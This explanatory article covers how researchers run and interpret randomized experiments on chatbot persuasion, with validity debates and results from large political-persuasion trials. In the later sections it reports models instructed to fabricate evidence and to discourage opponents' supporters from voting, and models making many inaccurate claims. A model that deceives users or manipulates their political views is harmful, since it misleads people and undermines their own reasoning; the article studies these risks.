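# Measuring How Persuasive Language Models Are: Controlled Experiments and Realistic Use

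## How an experiment on chatbot persuasion works

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can discuss almost any political or personal question, and whoever controls a model can instruct it to argue for one side. To measure how much such a conversation changes people's minds, researchers mostly run randomized experiments. They pay people to chat with a model, give a comparison group a neutral task, and then compare the two groups' opinions.

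Suppose that in one of these experiments a ten-minute chat moves opinion by ten points on a 100-point scale. We can infer little from this result alone about the model's effect outside the experiment. The ten points measure persuasive capability, which is what a model can do to an attentive listener. Real-world influence is the total change that a model causes in a population under actual conditions, and it also depends on how many people have such a chat, how long they stay in it and whether the change lasts. If one adult in a hundred has the chat, a ten-point effect on each of them moves the country's average opinion by a tenth of a point. Nature Asia (2025), a regional site of the publisher of the journal *Nature*, similarly cautioned that it is unclear whether the effects found in a set of election experiments would recur in real political environments.

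### The steps of a trial

A typical trial is a survey experiment, a randomized experiment run inside a questionnaire. The researchers usually begin by filing their hypotheses and planned analyses in a public registry, which makes it harder to pick an analysis later because it gives a favourable result. They then advertise the study on a paid online panel such as Prolific, a website where people answer questionnaires for money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paid about £12 an hour and accepted adults who were fluent in English. Recruits often have to pass a short writing test, which screens out people who won't type full sentences in a chat, and they read a consent form. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, used a form explaining that the study might involve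 a conversation with an AI model. Recruits who complete these steps become persuadees, the participants whose attitudes or behaviour the persuader tries to change.

The persuadee then gives a first rating, reading a policy statement and marking agreement with it from 0 to 100. Both of these teams averaged three such items so that one careless click would count for less. If nearly everyone already agrees with a statement, the ratings have little room to rise, a problem known as a ceiling effect. For this reason, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues picked issues with moderate public support for their first set of chats. In many trials, the persuadee also writes a few sentences explaining the rating, which the researchers can pass to the model so that it can tailor its argument.

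Software then randomly assigns each persuadee to the treatment group or the control group. In large groups, this spreads age, party, stubbornness, mood and all unmeasured traits about evenly between the two. A later difference between the groups is then hard to explain by who was in them, so researchers can draw a causal conclusion. Large trials also randomly assign people within the treatment group to different models or instructions, which lets researchers compare their effects in the same way.

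In the treatment group, the persuadee chats by text with a model that has been given hidden instructions on which position to argue for and often how to argue for it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues rotated eight versions of these instructions. One told the model to use as many facts and as much evidence as possible, another to tell stories, and another to draw out the persuadee's own views before making any argument. The simplest told it only to be as persuasive as it could. In their trials, a chat ran for two to ten turns, each consisting of one message from the persuadee and one reply. Persuadees who left after the second turn still received full payment. Other teams fix the length more tightly. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, used three rounds in their trial on the American presidential election.

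The model may persuade in harmless or harmful ways during those turns. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour, including an honest appeal to reasons and evidence. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

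Experiments in this field usually use an active control, in which the control group also has a conversation, but on an unrelated topic. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), an experiment on how chatbots affect views of policy proposals, the control group talked about travel. Half of the experiment's topics concerned dealings between people and chatbots, so a pleasant chat about anything could have shifted opinions on them. Without an active control, the researchers would have counted that shift as persuasion.

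Not every trial does this, and the comparison group determines what the result measures. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) had its control group watch a video unrelated to politics or, in one part of the design, look at a blank page. Its estimate therefore includes any effect of chatting itself, which is probably small for a topic like the minimum wage. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that favoured one side. Their comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, so a result of zero would not mean that the model had persuaded nobody. Lin and colleagues had no neutral group in their American presidential trial. Half of the participants talked to a model arguing for Kamala Harris and half to one arguing for Donald Trump, so the difference between the halves combines two effects in opposite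 directions. If each model moved people four points towards its candidate, the difference would be eight.

After the chat, the participant answers the same attitude questions again, usually within minutes, and rates the conversation. The session ends with a debriefing. Lin and colleagues used theirs to tell participants that the researchers had instructed the models to persuade, warn them against treating the messages as impartial advice, and direct them to official election websites and other reliable sources.

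### From two ratings to an effect

All numbers in this part are invented. Two thousand people rate the statement "The government should replace fuel tax with a charge for every mile driven". A thousand of them then talk to a model that argues for the charge, and the other thousand talk to a model about cooking.

| Group (invented numbers) | Mean first rating | Mean second rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
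| Treatment: chat for the charge | 48 | 59 | +11 |
| Active control: chat about cooking | 48 | 50 | +2 |

The effect is the change in the treatment group minus the change in the control group:

(59 − 48) − (50 − 48) = 11 − 2 = 9 percentage points.

The treatment group's 11-point change overstates the model's effect, because the control group moved by two points without hearing any argument about road charges. Writing out their reasons may have led some people to reconsider, or they may have used the slider differently the second time. Whatever the cause, it also affected the treatment group, so that part of the change should not be attributed to the model.

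The correction from the control group becomes larger when researchers look only at people who disagreed at the start. Some of those people gave a low first rating by accident or because they were in a bad mood, and their second rating will tend to rise without any persuasion. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose the initial opponents' average rating goes from 25 to 43 in the treatment group and from 25 to 31 in the control group. The model has moved them by 12 points, but a before-and-after comparison without a control group would have given 18.

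If the groups start level, as here, subtracting the second ratings alone also gives nine. The first rating still earns its place, because it removes noise. Researchers usually fit a regression of roughly this form:

second rating = a + b × first rating + τ × group + error,

where "group" is 1 for treatment and 0 for control, and τ (tau) is the effect. Let the second ratings have a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average, of 30 points. With a thousand people in each group, the second ratings alone give an effect of 9 with a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 points either way. If first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, including the first rating cuts the margin to about 1.6. To get that precision without it, the researchers would need almost three times as many people.

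The effect can also be expressed in standard deviations. Dividing nine points by 30, the standard deviation of people's ratings, gives 0.3. This unit allows comparisons between a 100-point scale and a seven-point one. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured attitudes on seven-point scales and reported those effects in standardized units. However, an analyst might instead divide by the standard deviation of the changes in people's ratings. In the invented trial that is about 19, so the same nine points become 0.47. One paper's headline figure can therefore be about 1.5 times another's even when both found the same effect.

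The meaning of an effect in percentage points depends on the outcome measured. On the scale, a nine-point effect is an average shift. Everyone may have moved by nine points, or 18 people in a hundred may have moved by fifty points and the rest not at all, so the figure does not mean that nine people in a hundred changed sides. When the outcome is an action, the effect is a difference in the share of people who took it. If 20% of the control group and 29% of the treatment group sign a petition, the effect is nine percentage points, or nine more signers in every hundred people.

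Akbulut and colleagues report a third kind of figure, the odds ratio, for outcomes such as whether a person crossed from one side of the scale to the other. The odds of an event are the share of people who experience it divided by the share who don't. If 30% cross over in the control group and 40% in the treatment group, the odds ratio is (0.40/0.60) ÷ (0.30/0.70), or about 1.56. If the shares are 2% and 3%, the odds ratio is about 1.52, even though the difference is one person in a hundred instead of ten. An odds ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the underlying shares.

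### Four kinds of validity

A trial can follow every step above and still give misleading results. Methodologists group the ways this happens into four categories, and the road-charge trial could fail in each of them.

Internal validity is the degree to which a study shows that the treatment, and nothing else, caused the measured difference. Randomization protects it when people are assigned to groups, but departures after that can weaken it. For example, 50 firm opponents of the charge, all with a first rating of 10, might find the model irritating and close the window before the second rating, while nobody leaves the chat about cooking. If they had stayed, they would have answered 10 again. Without them, the treatment group's second rating averages 61.6 instead of 59, and a simple comparison with the control group gives an effect of 11.6. Adjusting for the first ratings lowers this to 9.6,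 which is still too high because the people who left were those the model had failed to persuade.

Real trials also lose people this way. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assignment, with some evidence that the losses differed between conditions. As a check, they replaced each missing second rating with the same person's first rating, which assumes that the chat had no effect on anyone who left. In the invented case, this restores exactly nine points. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found uneven dropout in two of their four studies and computed bounds instead. They removed the highest or the lowest scores from the group that had kept a larger share of its participants, to see how far selective dropout could have moved the estimate in either direction.

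External validity is the degree to which a study's result holds for other people, settings, treatments and outcomes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against relying heavily on whichever participants are easiest to recruit. The road-charge trial has this weakness. People who answer questionnaires for money are used to reading text on a screen and may be more at ease with chatbots than other people, and a driver who would never join a panel might not be persuaded. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues acknowledge that their own sample does not represent the British population. They respond that weighting it to match the census on age, sex and education made no real difference, and that in earlier research the effects found among online crowd-workers correlated strongly with those found in nationally representative surveys. That correlation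 is good evidence that if one kind of message beats another on the panel, it will probably do so elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the size of an effect, as they acknowledge, and so about whether the ten points would hold outside the panel.

Ecological validity is the degree to which a study resembles the real situation it represents. The road-charge trial uses forced exposure, meaning that the researchers assign people to receive an argument on a topic they did not choose and pay them for their time. At home, the same people could ignore the chatbot or stop to look up one of its claims. Some trials also prevent participants from looking things up. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, did not let participants leave the browser window, because some tasks involved donating to made-up non-profit organizations and a quick search would have revealed that they were fictional. Such restrictions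 protect the experiment but make it less realistic, a conflict found throughout the field. Ecological validity is only one part of external validity, however. A result from an artificial setting may still hold outside it, and findings from a very realistic study in one country may not apply well to another.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the thing it is named after. The researchers in the road-charge trial want to interpret their nine points as a change of belief, but they measured only slider positions, minutes after a chatbot had spent the whole conversation praising road charges. Some persuadees will have guessed what the researchers wanted and moved the slider to oblige, which is called a demand effect. Comparison with the active control doesn't remove this effect, because a chat about cooking gives no hint about which answer on road charges would please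 the researchers. Researchers can address the problem by repeating the items weeks later or by measuring something that takes more effort than moving a slider. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues counted a petition as signed only if the person went to a separate website, entered a name and email address and agreed to receive updates from the organization behind it. Such a signature is harder to attribute to politeness, although the person still gives it in a paid session, shortly after the chat.

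## Why experimental control and realism conflict

Akbulut and colleagues kept their participants inside one browser window because searching the web would have spoiled the experiment. Social scientists have long worried about this trade-off between control and realism. In 1957, the American psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the distinction between internal and external validity, and observed that the controls that secure the first often harm the second.

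Premise 1: To show that one thing causes another, a researcher must hold everything else fixed.

Researchers fix conditions that vary in ordinary life. In a chatbot trial, these include how attentive participants are, the topic, whom or what they talk to, and how soon afterwards someone asks for their opinion.

Premise 3: A result applies directly only to the conditions under which the researcher obtained it.

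Conclusion: The more a researcher fixes, the narrower the range of conditions to which the result directly applies.

The conclusion is a fair description of most chatbot trials, but the first premise is too strong, the second has exceptions, and whether the third holds depends largely on what "directly" means.

### What control is needed for

Some experiments fit Premise 1 exactly. *Experimental Designs for Political Communication Research* (Iyengar, 2008) describes television advertisements from the 1990 race for governor of California that had the same pictures and differed in only a few words. The candidate "said no" to oil drilling off the coast in one version and "said yes" in the other. If viewers of the two versions differed in their intention to vote, the wording must have caused the difference.

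A researcher who assigns people at random does not have to hold everything else constant. Randomization spreads distractions such as ringing phones and noisy children evenly between the groups, just as it spreads age and party affiliation. Holding conditions constant still helps the researcher know exactly what the treatment was, make sure that people receive it, and reduce random variation in the results.

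These benefits save researchers a lot of money. Suppose the invented argument for road charges moves everyone who reads it by nine points, and a researcher sends it to people at home, where one in five reads it. The average effect of sending it is 1.8 points. This is the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of assigning people to a treatment, whether or not they receive it. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of participants, so the researcher needs 25 times as many people, 50,000 instead of 2,000, to measure an effect a fifth as large with the same relative precision.

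The main objection to the trade-off is that control and realism conflict in practice but not in principle. A field experiment, run where people carry on an ordinary activity, can be realistic and still randomize as strictly as any laboratory study, though this is harder to do. An artificial study can also lack both control and realism. If a researcher pays students to chat with a model, recruits no control group and then asks them whether they feel persuaded, the results show neither what the model caused nor what would happen elsewhere.

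Studies in realistic settings that lack random assignment can get even the direction of an effect wrong. Iyengar recounts a dispute over whether negative campaign advertising discourages voting. In experiments, seeing negative advertisements made people less likely to intend to vote. Survey researchers, who asked people which advertisements they remembered, concluded that negative advertising raised turnout. But people who follow campaigns closely are more likely both to remember the advertisements and to vote, so remembering and voting would be correlated even if the advertisements had no effect. When researchers corrected for this in the survey data, the estimated effect on turnout became negative, consistent with the experiments.

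Premise 2 also holds better for some messages than for others. Iyengar notes that most television viewers see political advertisements during breaks in programmes they chose for other reasons. Forcing people to watch an advertisement in an experiment is therefore fairly close to real life. But people who dislike politics can avoid the news. They can also avoid political conversations with a chatbot, which take more effort than news because the person has to start the conversation and keep typing. Forced exposure is therefore less realistic in a chatbot trial than in a trial of television advertising.

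### Hovland's puzzle, and a direct test

In 1959, the psychologist Carl Hovland compared experiments on persuasion with surveys of real audiences. Experiments commonly found that a message changed the opinions of a large part of its audience, while surveys suggested that mass communication affected few people. Hovland attributed this gap to differences between the two settings rather than concluding that one method was wrong. In an experiment, everyone in the treatment group receives the message, whereas exposure in everyday life is mostly voluntary, and a political message tends to reach people who already care about politics. Surveys also reach people in their usual surroundings, where they have talked the message over with friends and family, and those conversations have their own effects.

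Another explanation is that surveys measure exposure unreliably, as Hovland pointed out. Later work summarized by Iyengar supports this. In one set of experiments, more than half of the people who had seen a political advertisement could not recall it about thirty minutes later. In another, nearly half of a control group that had not seen a public service message said that they had seen it or could not remember.

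Errors like these make a real effect look smaller. Suppose that half of a population sees a message that moves viewers by ten points, that half of the viewers report seeing it, and that a quarter of the non-viewers wrongly report the same. Two-thirds of those who say they saw it really did, but so did 40% of those who say they did not, so a survey that compares the two groups will find a difference of about 2.7 points. The gap that Hovland described therefore exists partly because messages have less effect where people can avoid them, and partly because surveys miss some of the effect that messages do have. The size of the gap doesn't show how much to discount a laboratory result.

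The studies Hovland compared also differed in their messages, audiences and dates. A cleaner test would send the same message to similar people at the same time and vary only the setting. Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013) ran such a test in Tallahassee, Florida, in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*. They drew 12,000 registered voters from the area around the city centre and randomly assigned half to a laboratory experiment and half to a field experiment.

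People in the laboratory experiment were offered $30 to come to a university campus. The treatment group read four newspaper stories, mostly about the governor's plans to cut state workers' pay and benefits, and then answered questions. In the field experiment, the treatment households received a free Sunday newspaper containing the same stories and a flyer saying they had won it in a draw. A questionnaire arrived by post after the second Sunday. The control groups answered the same questions but did not get the stories or the free paper.

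In the laboratory, approval of the governor was nine percentage points lower among people who had read the stories. In the field, it was one point higher among people who received the newspaper, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Support for cuts in property and business taxes fell by 13 points in the laboratory and by three in the field. Across all 17 questions, the laboratory effects were about three points larger on average.

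This is good evidence that setting matters, but the three-point gap may overstate how much. On most questions neither setting produced a clear effect, and on one, about preferring spending cuts to tax rises, only the field experiment did. The difference between settings was statistically significant on only four questions, and on three of those only at a lenient threshold. The averages also ignore whether an effect was positive or negative, so random variation increases them. The laboratory results varied more because only 417 people took part there, compared with 1,135 in the field. On the six questions that the stories did not address, the measured effects averaged about two points in the laboratory and about one in the field, so perhaps a third of the gap is noise.

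The four questions on which the settings differed significantly were all closely related to the stories. Jerit and colleagues had predicted this. When the link between a story and a question is obvious, participants can more easily guess what the researchers expect, and the relevant thoughts are still fresh. But the two settings differed in several ways at once. People in the laboratory could hardly avoid the stories, knew that researchers were studying them, and answered within minutes instead of days. Some evidence suggests that the gap narrows when the delays are more alike, so the laboratory effect may have been larger partly because it had less time to fade.

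### Experiments that ask what can happen

These concerns matter to researchers who want to generalize a result beyond the laboratory, but the psychologist Douglas Mook argued in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) that researchers often have no such aim. Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999), who call his argument elegant, describe four cases in which he defended artificial settings. First, a researcher may ask whether something can happen, even if it rarely does. Second, a theory may predict what should happen in the laboratory, so the laboratory is the right place to test it. Third, an effect must be strong if it appears even under unnatural conditions that should have prevented it. Fourth, some laboratory conditions have no counterpart elsewhere, so asking whether the result generalizes makes no sense.

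Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, thought that this defence might not go far enough, because artificial data can be exactly what is needed to test a theory. Many chatbot trials fit the first of Mook's cases. When a trial tests whether a model can change the mind of someone who reads its arguments, it makes little sense to criticise it for having participants read them.

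But this defence covers only the claims that Mook had in mind. Using the result "the model shifted these participants by nine points" to forecast an election requires the generalization that Mook set aside, and that generalization needs separate reasons. Making the trial look more lifelike may not supply them. Berkowitz and Donnerstein (1982) argued in *External validity is more than skin deep* that generalization depends much more on the meaning participants give to the situation and their own actions than on surface resemblance to daily life. A participant might take an argument in a plain text box seriously but treat a chat window copied from a popular app as a paid chore. Berkowitz and Donnerstein also stressed that whether a laboratory result generalizes is an empirical question.

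This is why the word "directly" in Premise 3 matters. If an argument works equally well on tired and alert people, a result from testing only alert people also holds for tired people. Fixing a condition limits how widely a result applies only if the effect depends on that condition, and researchers usually have to vary the condition to find out whether it does.

### Four separate questions about generalization

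Whether a study's findings generalize is four separate questions, about people, settings, treatments and outcomes. Findings can generalize well to other people, for example, but poorly to other settings, treatments and outcomes.

The Tallahassee field experiment shows how much these can differ. Its setting was very natural, since people received a real newspaper at home and could throw it away unread. But its participants were voters who lived within five miles of the centre of a state capital, did not already subscribe to the paper, and were among the one in five recipients who returned a questionnaire. The treatment was one newspaper's coverage, over a few weeks, of a budget fight that threatened state workers, a subject that presumably mattered more in Tallahassee than in Miami.

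The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ecological Validity* distinguishes four aspects of realism: the physical setting, the information participants receive, the responses they give and the results that follow. A chatbot trial might use a commercial model on the participant's own phone, which makes the setting and the information realistic, but record the response on a 100-point slider, which people rarely use outside questionnaires. None of the four aspects covers who participates, so a trial could be realistic in all of them and still provide little evidence about people who never join survey panels.

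A chatbot trial tests particular models with particular instructions on particular topics, so its results may not apply to AI persuasion in general. Another model may be more persuasive, and the same model may be less persuasive on a topic where people have already heard the main arguments. Adding participants doesn't solve this problem if they all discuss the same topic. Researchers can address it by varying the topics, models and instructions within a trial, as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did by using eight sets of instructions.

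Choosing which outcomes to measure raises a similar problem. A person may come to favour a policy more without becoming more willing to vote for it or to respect people who oppose it. Studies need to measure these outcomes separately, even when they result from the same conversation.

### What a language model adds to control

Persuasion researchers long found it hard to change how an argument reaches someone without also changing the argument. If one group reads a leaflet and another talks to a canvasser, the second group can reply, but it also gets different words, more time and human company. Tailoring a message to each participant used to require a person to write or choose it, which added a delay and a human element that the untailored message lacked.

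Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, gave this work to OpenAI's GPT-4 to test two popular ideas about persuasion. One is that a message works better when the persuader customizes it for the recipient. The other concerns elaboration, the mental effort a person puts into an argument, which a conversation should encourage. The researchers ran two survey experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 participants and one on politics in school classrooms with 1,819. The model argued against each participant's initial view, and software assigned a side to participants with neutral views. A programming error gave all the neutral participants in the immigration study the pro-immigration side.

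The experiments had four treatments:

- a single generic message;
- a single message tailored to the participant's demographic and political details;
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case directly;
- a six-turn motivational interview, a counselling technique in which the questioner helps people find their own reasons to change.

One control group chatted with the model about board games, and the other read a message about them. The researchers predicted that each treatment would be more persuasive than the one listed before it.

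They then checked whether they had varied the delivery and kept the arguments the same. They used software to convert everything the model had written for each participant into a list of 1,024 numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and plotted the results. The texts formed a separate cluster for each treatment. The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o, reduce each text to one sentence stating its core argument, and plotted those sentences the same way. This time the main division was between liberal and conservative arguments, and the treatments overlapped heavily, which showed that the content had stayed largely the same while the delivery changed.

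Attitudes moved by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but the treatments did not rank in the predicted order. The generic message did about as well as the tailored message and the direct conversation. The motivational interview was often the weakest and had no clear effect on immigration attitudes. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about two points between treatments, so any advantage of tailoring or conversation was probably smaller than that.

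The experiment was less tightly controlled than the plots suggest. The researchers told the model not to introduce new arguments in the motivational interview, so any arguments had to come from the participants. A one-sentence summary may hide this difference. The model also received personal details in both kinds of conversation, so comparing the direct conversation with the generic message mixes the effect of interaction with that of customization. Comparing it with the tailored message better isolates the effect of interaction.

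Mook defended this sort of experiment. The two theories predict a result that did not occur in this trial, which counts against them whether or not anyone would choose to discuss immigration with GPT-4. However, Argyle and colleagues raise the possibility that elaboration depends on a motivation that participants in a randomized experiment do not have. If so, the artificial setting removed a condition that the elaboration theory requires, and the trial was a less severe test of that theory than it looks.

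The design also eases the trade-off in one respect. GPT-4 wrote a new text for each participant in the treatment groups, so the result does not depend on the quirks of a single text. In older experiments, researchers who wanted every participant to get the same argument usually gave them all the same words. Here the researchers controlled the type of message but let the wording vary, which gives better grounds for applying the result to other messages of that type. Varying the wording does not make the experiment more realistic in other respects. The participants were still paid members of an online panel who answered straight after a brief exchange.

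Participants' answers also show why different outcomes should be considered separately. The researchers asked whether people who disagreed with the participant on the issue were reasonable and deserved respect. Participants' views of these people improved clearly only after the two kinds of conversation about classrooms, perhaps because the model often argued for tolerance in them. On immigration, participants' attitudes moved closer to the other side's without a matching rise in respect for people on that side.

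### Capability and influence

One well-run trial is enough to establish that a language model can persuade people. The artificial features that critics object to often help here, because a researcher who wants to know what happens when people follow an argument has to make sure that they follow it. By this standard, Argyle and colleagues have good evidence that GPT-4 could shift attitudes on two divisive subjects.

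A claim about real-world influence concerns an average over all the conditions in which people actually find themselves:

average effect in the population = sum over conditions of (share of people in the condition × effect in that condition).

In the following invented example, the trial of road charges supplies only the nine in the first row.

| Condition (invented numbers) | Share of adults | Effect on them | Contribution to the average |
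|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute chat, close attention | 1% | 9 points | 0.09 |
| One question, answer skimmed | 9% | 2 points | 0.18 |
| No contact with the chatbot | 90% | 0 points | 0 |

The population moves by 0.27 points on average, and two-thirds of that shift comes from people in a condition the trial did not study. Repeating the trial with ten times as many participants would make its nine-point estimate more precise but would not improve the estimate of influence on the population, because the uncertainty lies in the share of people in each condition and in the effect on people who skim. The table also leaves out the possibility that persuaded people talk to their friends or that a rival chatbot argues the other side.

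A language model could be less persuasive in everyday use than in a laboratory experiment, but it could also be more persuasive. Argyle and colleagues say that their effects might shrink among the distractions of ordinary life, but also that they do not know what longer or repeated exposure would do. Their participants encountered the model once, for a few minutes at most, while a chatbot that someone consults every day for a year has many more chances to persuade them.

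## What the large controlled trials establish

Argyle and colleagues tested one model on fewer than 4,000 people. Three later projects ran similar trials on a much larger scale, together covering four countries and at least 26 models.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest of these trials, a set of three studies in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part in more than one study. Most of the control group chatted with a model about everyday subjects such as cats, working from home or iPhones.

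Lin and colleagues studied elections in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. In August and September 2024, 2,306 Americans talked to a model arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Shortly before the vote, another 501 people discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. The researchers added experiments on the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland while *Nature* was reviewing the work. *Nature* later published the referees' reports and the researchers' replies in the paper's peer-review file.

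In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le compared chatbots with campaign advertising. They ran two experiments in August and November 2025, with 19,145 participants and seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The models were among the most advanced at the time, but newer ones have since overtaken them.

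### How far opinions moved

Conversations in the British trials averaged seven turns and nine minutes. They moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points on the 100-point scale, and by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed with the policy.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also estimated how much persuasion someone could achieve by combining the best model, instructions and training. They used a statistical model to predict which combinations would persuade most, then measured the effect in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. Each conversation's prediction came from other conversations, so none could enter the top 500 because of its own lucky result. The effect in those 500 was 15.9 points overall and 26.1 among people who initially opposed the position being argued.

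A message that takes a minute to read had about two-thirds of the effect of a nine-minute conversation. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and one by the larger GPT-4.5 moved them by 6.9. Conversations with the same models moved people 2.9 and 3.6 points more, respectively.

Effects in the American presidential trial were much smaller. The main measure, a scale from 0 for Harris to 100 for Trump, moved by about three points. Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. Support for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher among people who talked to the pro-Harris model than among those who talked to the pro-Trump model. The corresponding difference in support for Trump was 2.2 points. In Canada the differences were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and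 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. Support for the psychedelics measure moved by 10 to 23 points, depending on the group.

The researchers suggest that Americans already knew so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a chatbot had little to add. Two referees raised another possibility during review. In the American trial, the model was told to win people over to its candidate and also to make the other candidate's supporters less likely to vote. A Harris supporter might therefore hear both that Trump was the better choice and that voting was not worth the trouble. The researchers accepted that such mixed messages might have weakened the effect. The attempt to discourage voting failed, since opponents' stated likelihood of voting barely changed.

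Chen, Kalla and Le measured the share of people who took the chatbot's side on one of two American policies. In their first experiment, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents by 20.3 percentage points. A 30- to 60-second video of a person making the case raised it by 13.5 points. Chatbots arguing against a $15 minimum wage moved 13.6% of people to their side. These figures are shares of people who changed sides, so they are not comparable with the average shifts in the British trials.

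Anthropic's Claude models had the largest overall effects in both experiments. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people and xAI's Grok 4, the weakest, moved 11.8%. The models in the middle were too close to rank with confidence.

### What made the models more persuasive

The British trials randomly assigned people to different models, instructions and training methods, so the researchers could estimate what each added.

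| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Newer instead of older version of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Reward model, added to open models | 2.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computation in initial training | 1.6 |
| Reward model, added to commercial models | 0.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations | 0.3 (may be zero) |

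Four of these rows concern post-training, which adapts a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues fine-tuned the models by training them further to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first study, but this made little difference to how persuasive the models were.

The reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be, worked better. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This method made a version of Meta's Llama with only eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Someone without access to the largest commercial models could therefore build a persuasive chatbot.

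The evidence on size is less clear. Larger models were reliably more persuasive among those the researchers had adapted for conversation in the same way, but there was no clear relationship among commercial models. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than both GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, so the difference in their persuasiveness presumably came from post-training. OpenAI has not published enough about that training for outsiders to identify which part mattered.

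Personalization had a small effect in every form the researchers tried. In the first study, they gave some models the participant's initial rating and written reasons. Later they added age, party, education and other details. However, the models without this information could still read and answer what people wrote during the chat. The 0.4 points therefore measure only the benefit of giving a model this information, and not how much it helps to respond to someone's objections. Lin and colleagues told some models in Poland to use only arguments with broad appeal, and found that this did not significantly reduce persuasiveness either.

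### Facts and their accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested eight instructions, and the one telling the model to use facts and evidence was the most effective. Telling the model to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, worked less well than telling it only to be persuasive. The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that instructions that produced more claims also produced larger shifts in opinion, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. They estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all their conditions.

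Chen, Kalla and Le used the same instruction and found no overall advantage. It seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5, raising its effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points, but it cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. They tested only two issues, compared with several hundred in Britain, but a loss this large is hard to reconcile with a general rule that more facts persuade more people. The instruction may make some models write in a style that people find less convincing.

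Across the British trials, 81% of the models' claims scored above 50 on a 100-point accuracy scale. A model with web search scored the claims, and its scores agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Accuracy fell when models made more claims. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate. Participants therefore read roughly nine or ten inaccurate claims when the model was told to use facts, compared with about two otherwise.

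This doesn't show that falsehoods persuade people. In one part of the second study, the researchers told a large Llama model to invent evidence whenever that would help. Its persuasiveness did not rise and may have fallen slightly. But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of the effect of systematic lying. Lin and colleagues found that models arguing for the more right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims in all three countries but were not more persuasive. However, they did not assign accuracy at random, and they acknowledge in the peer-review file that only an experiment that did so could show its effect.

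### What the designs rule out

With so many participants, random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much from the start. But the researchers assigned only the model and its instructions. The number of claims in a conversation also depended on what the participant wrote, so participants who saw more claims may already have differed from those who saw fewer.

One comparison with advertising was not randomized. Chen, Kalla and Le had planned to show some participants an advertisement against the minimum wage, but a technical fault showed them a blank page instead. The researchers moved these people into the control group and used an estimate from their own earlier study, where the advertisement had shifted 9.7% of viewers. After they reweighted that sample to resemble the new one, the estimate fell to 5.9%. The chatbots' 13.6% is higher than either figure, but the size of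 the difference depends heavily on the reweighting. The comparison on college tuition was properly randomized.

The active control in the British trials rules out the possibility that opinions moved merely because people wrote down their reasons or chatted with a model. The two opposing models in the American election trial served a similar purpose. Thinking harder about the election for ten minutes might change someone's preference, but it would not move one group towards Harris and the other towards Trump.

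Preregistration matters in trials like these because they produce so many results. If a researcher tests a hundred effects that do not exist, about five will look significant at the usual threshold. One referee counted more than 40 analyses in the supplement to the election trials and asked for a correction for multiple comparisons. According to the peer-review file, the researchers first replied that it was unnecessary, because they had registered only one or two main outcomes per experiment and the predicted direction of each was obvious. They later added the correction and labelled the unregistered analyses. The main results remained significant, but one secondary finding, a difference between strong supporters and strong opponents of the psychedelics measure, did not, and the researchers removed their discussion of it.

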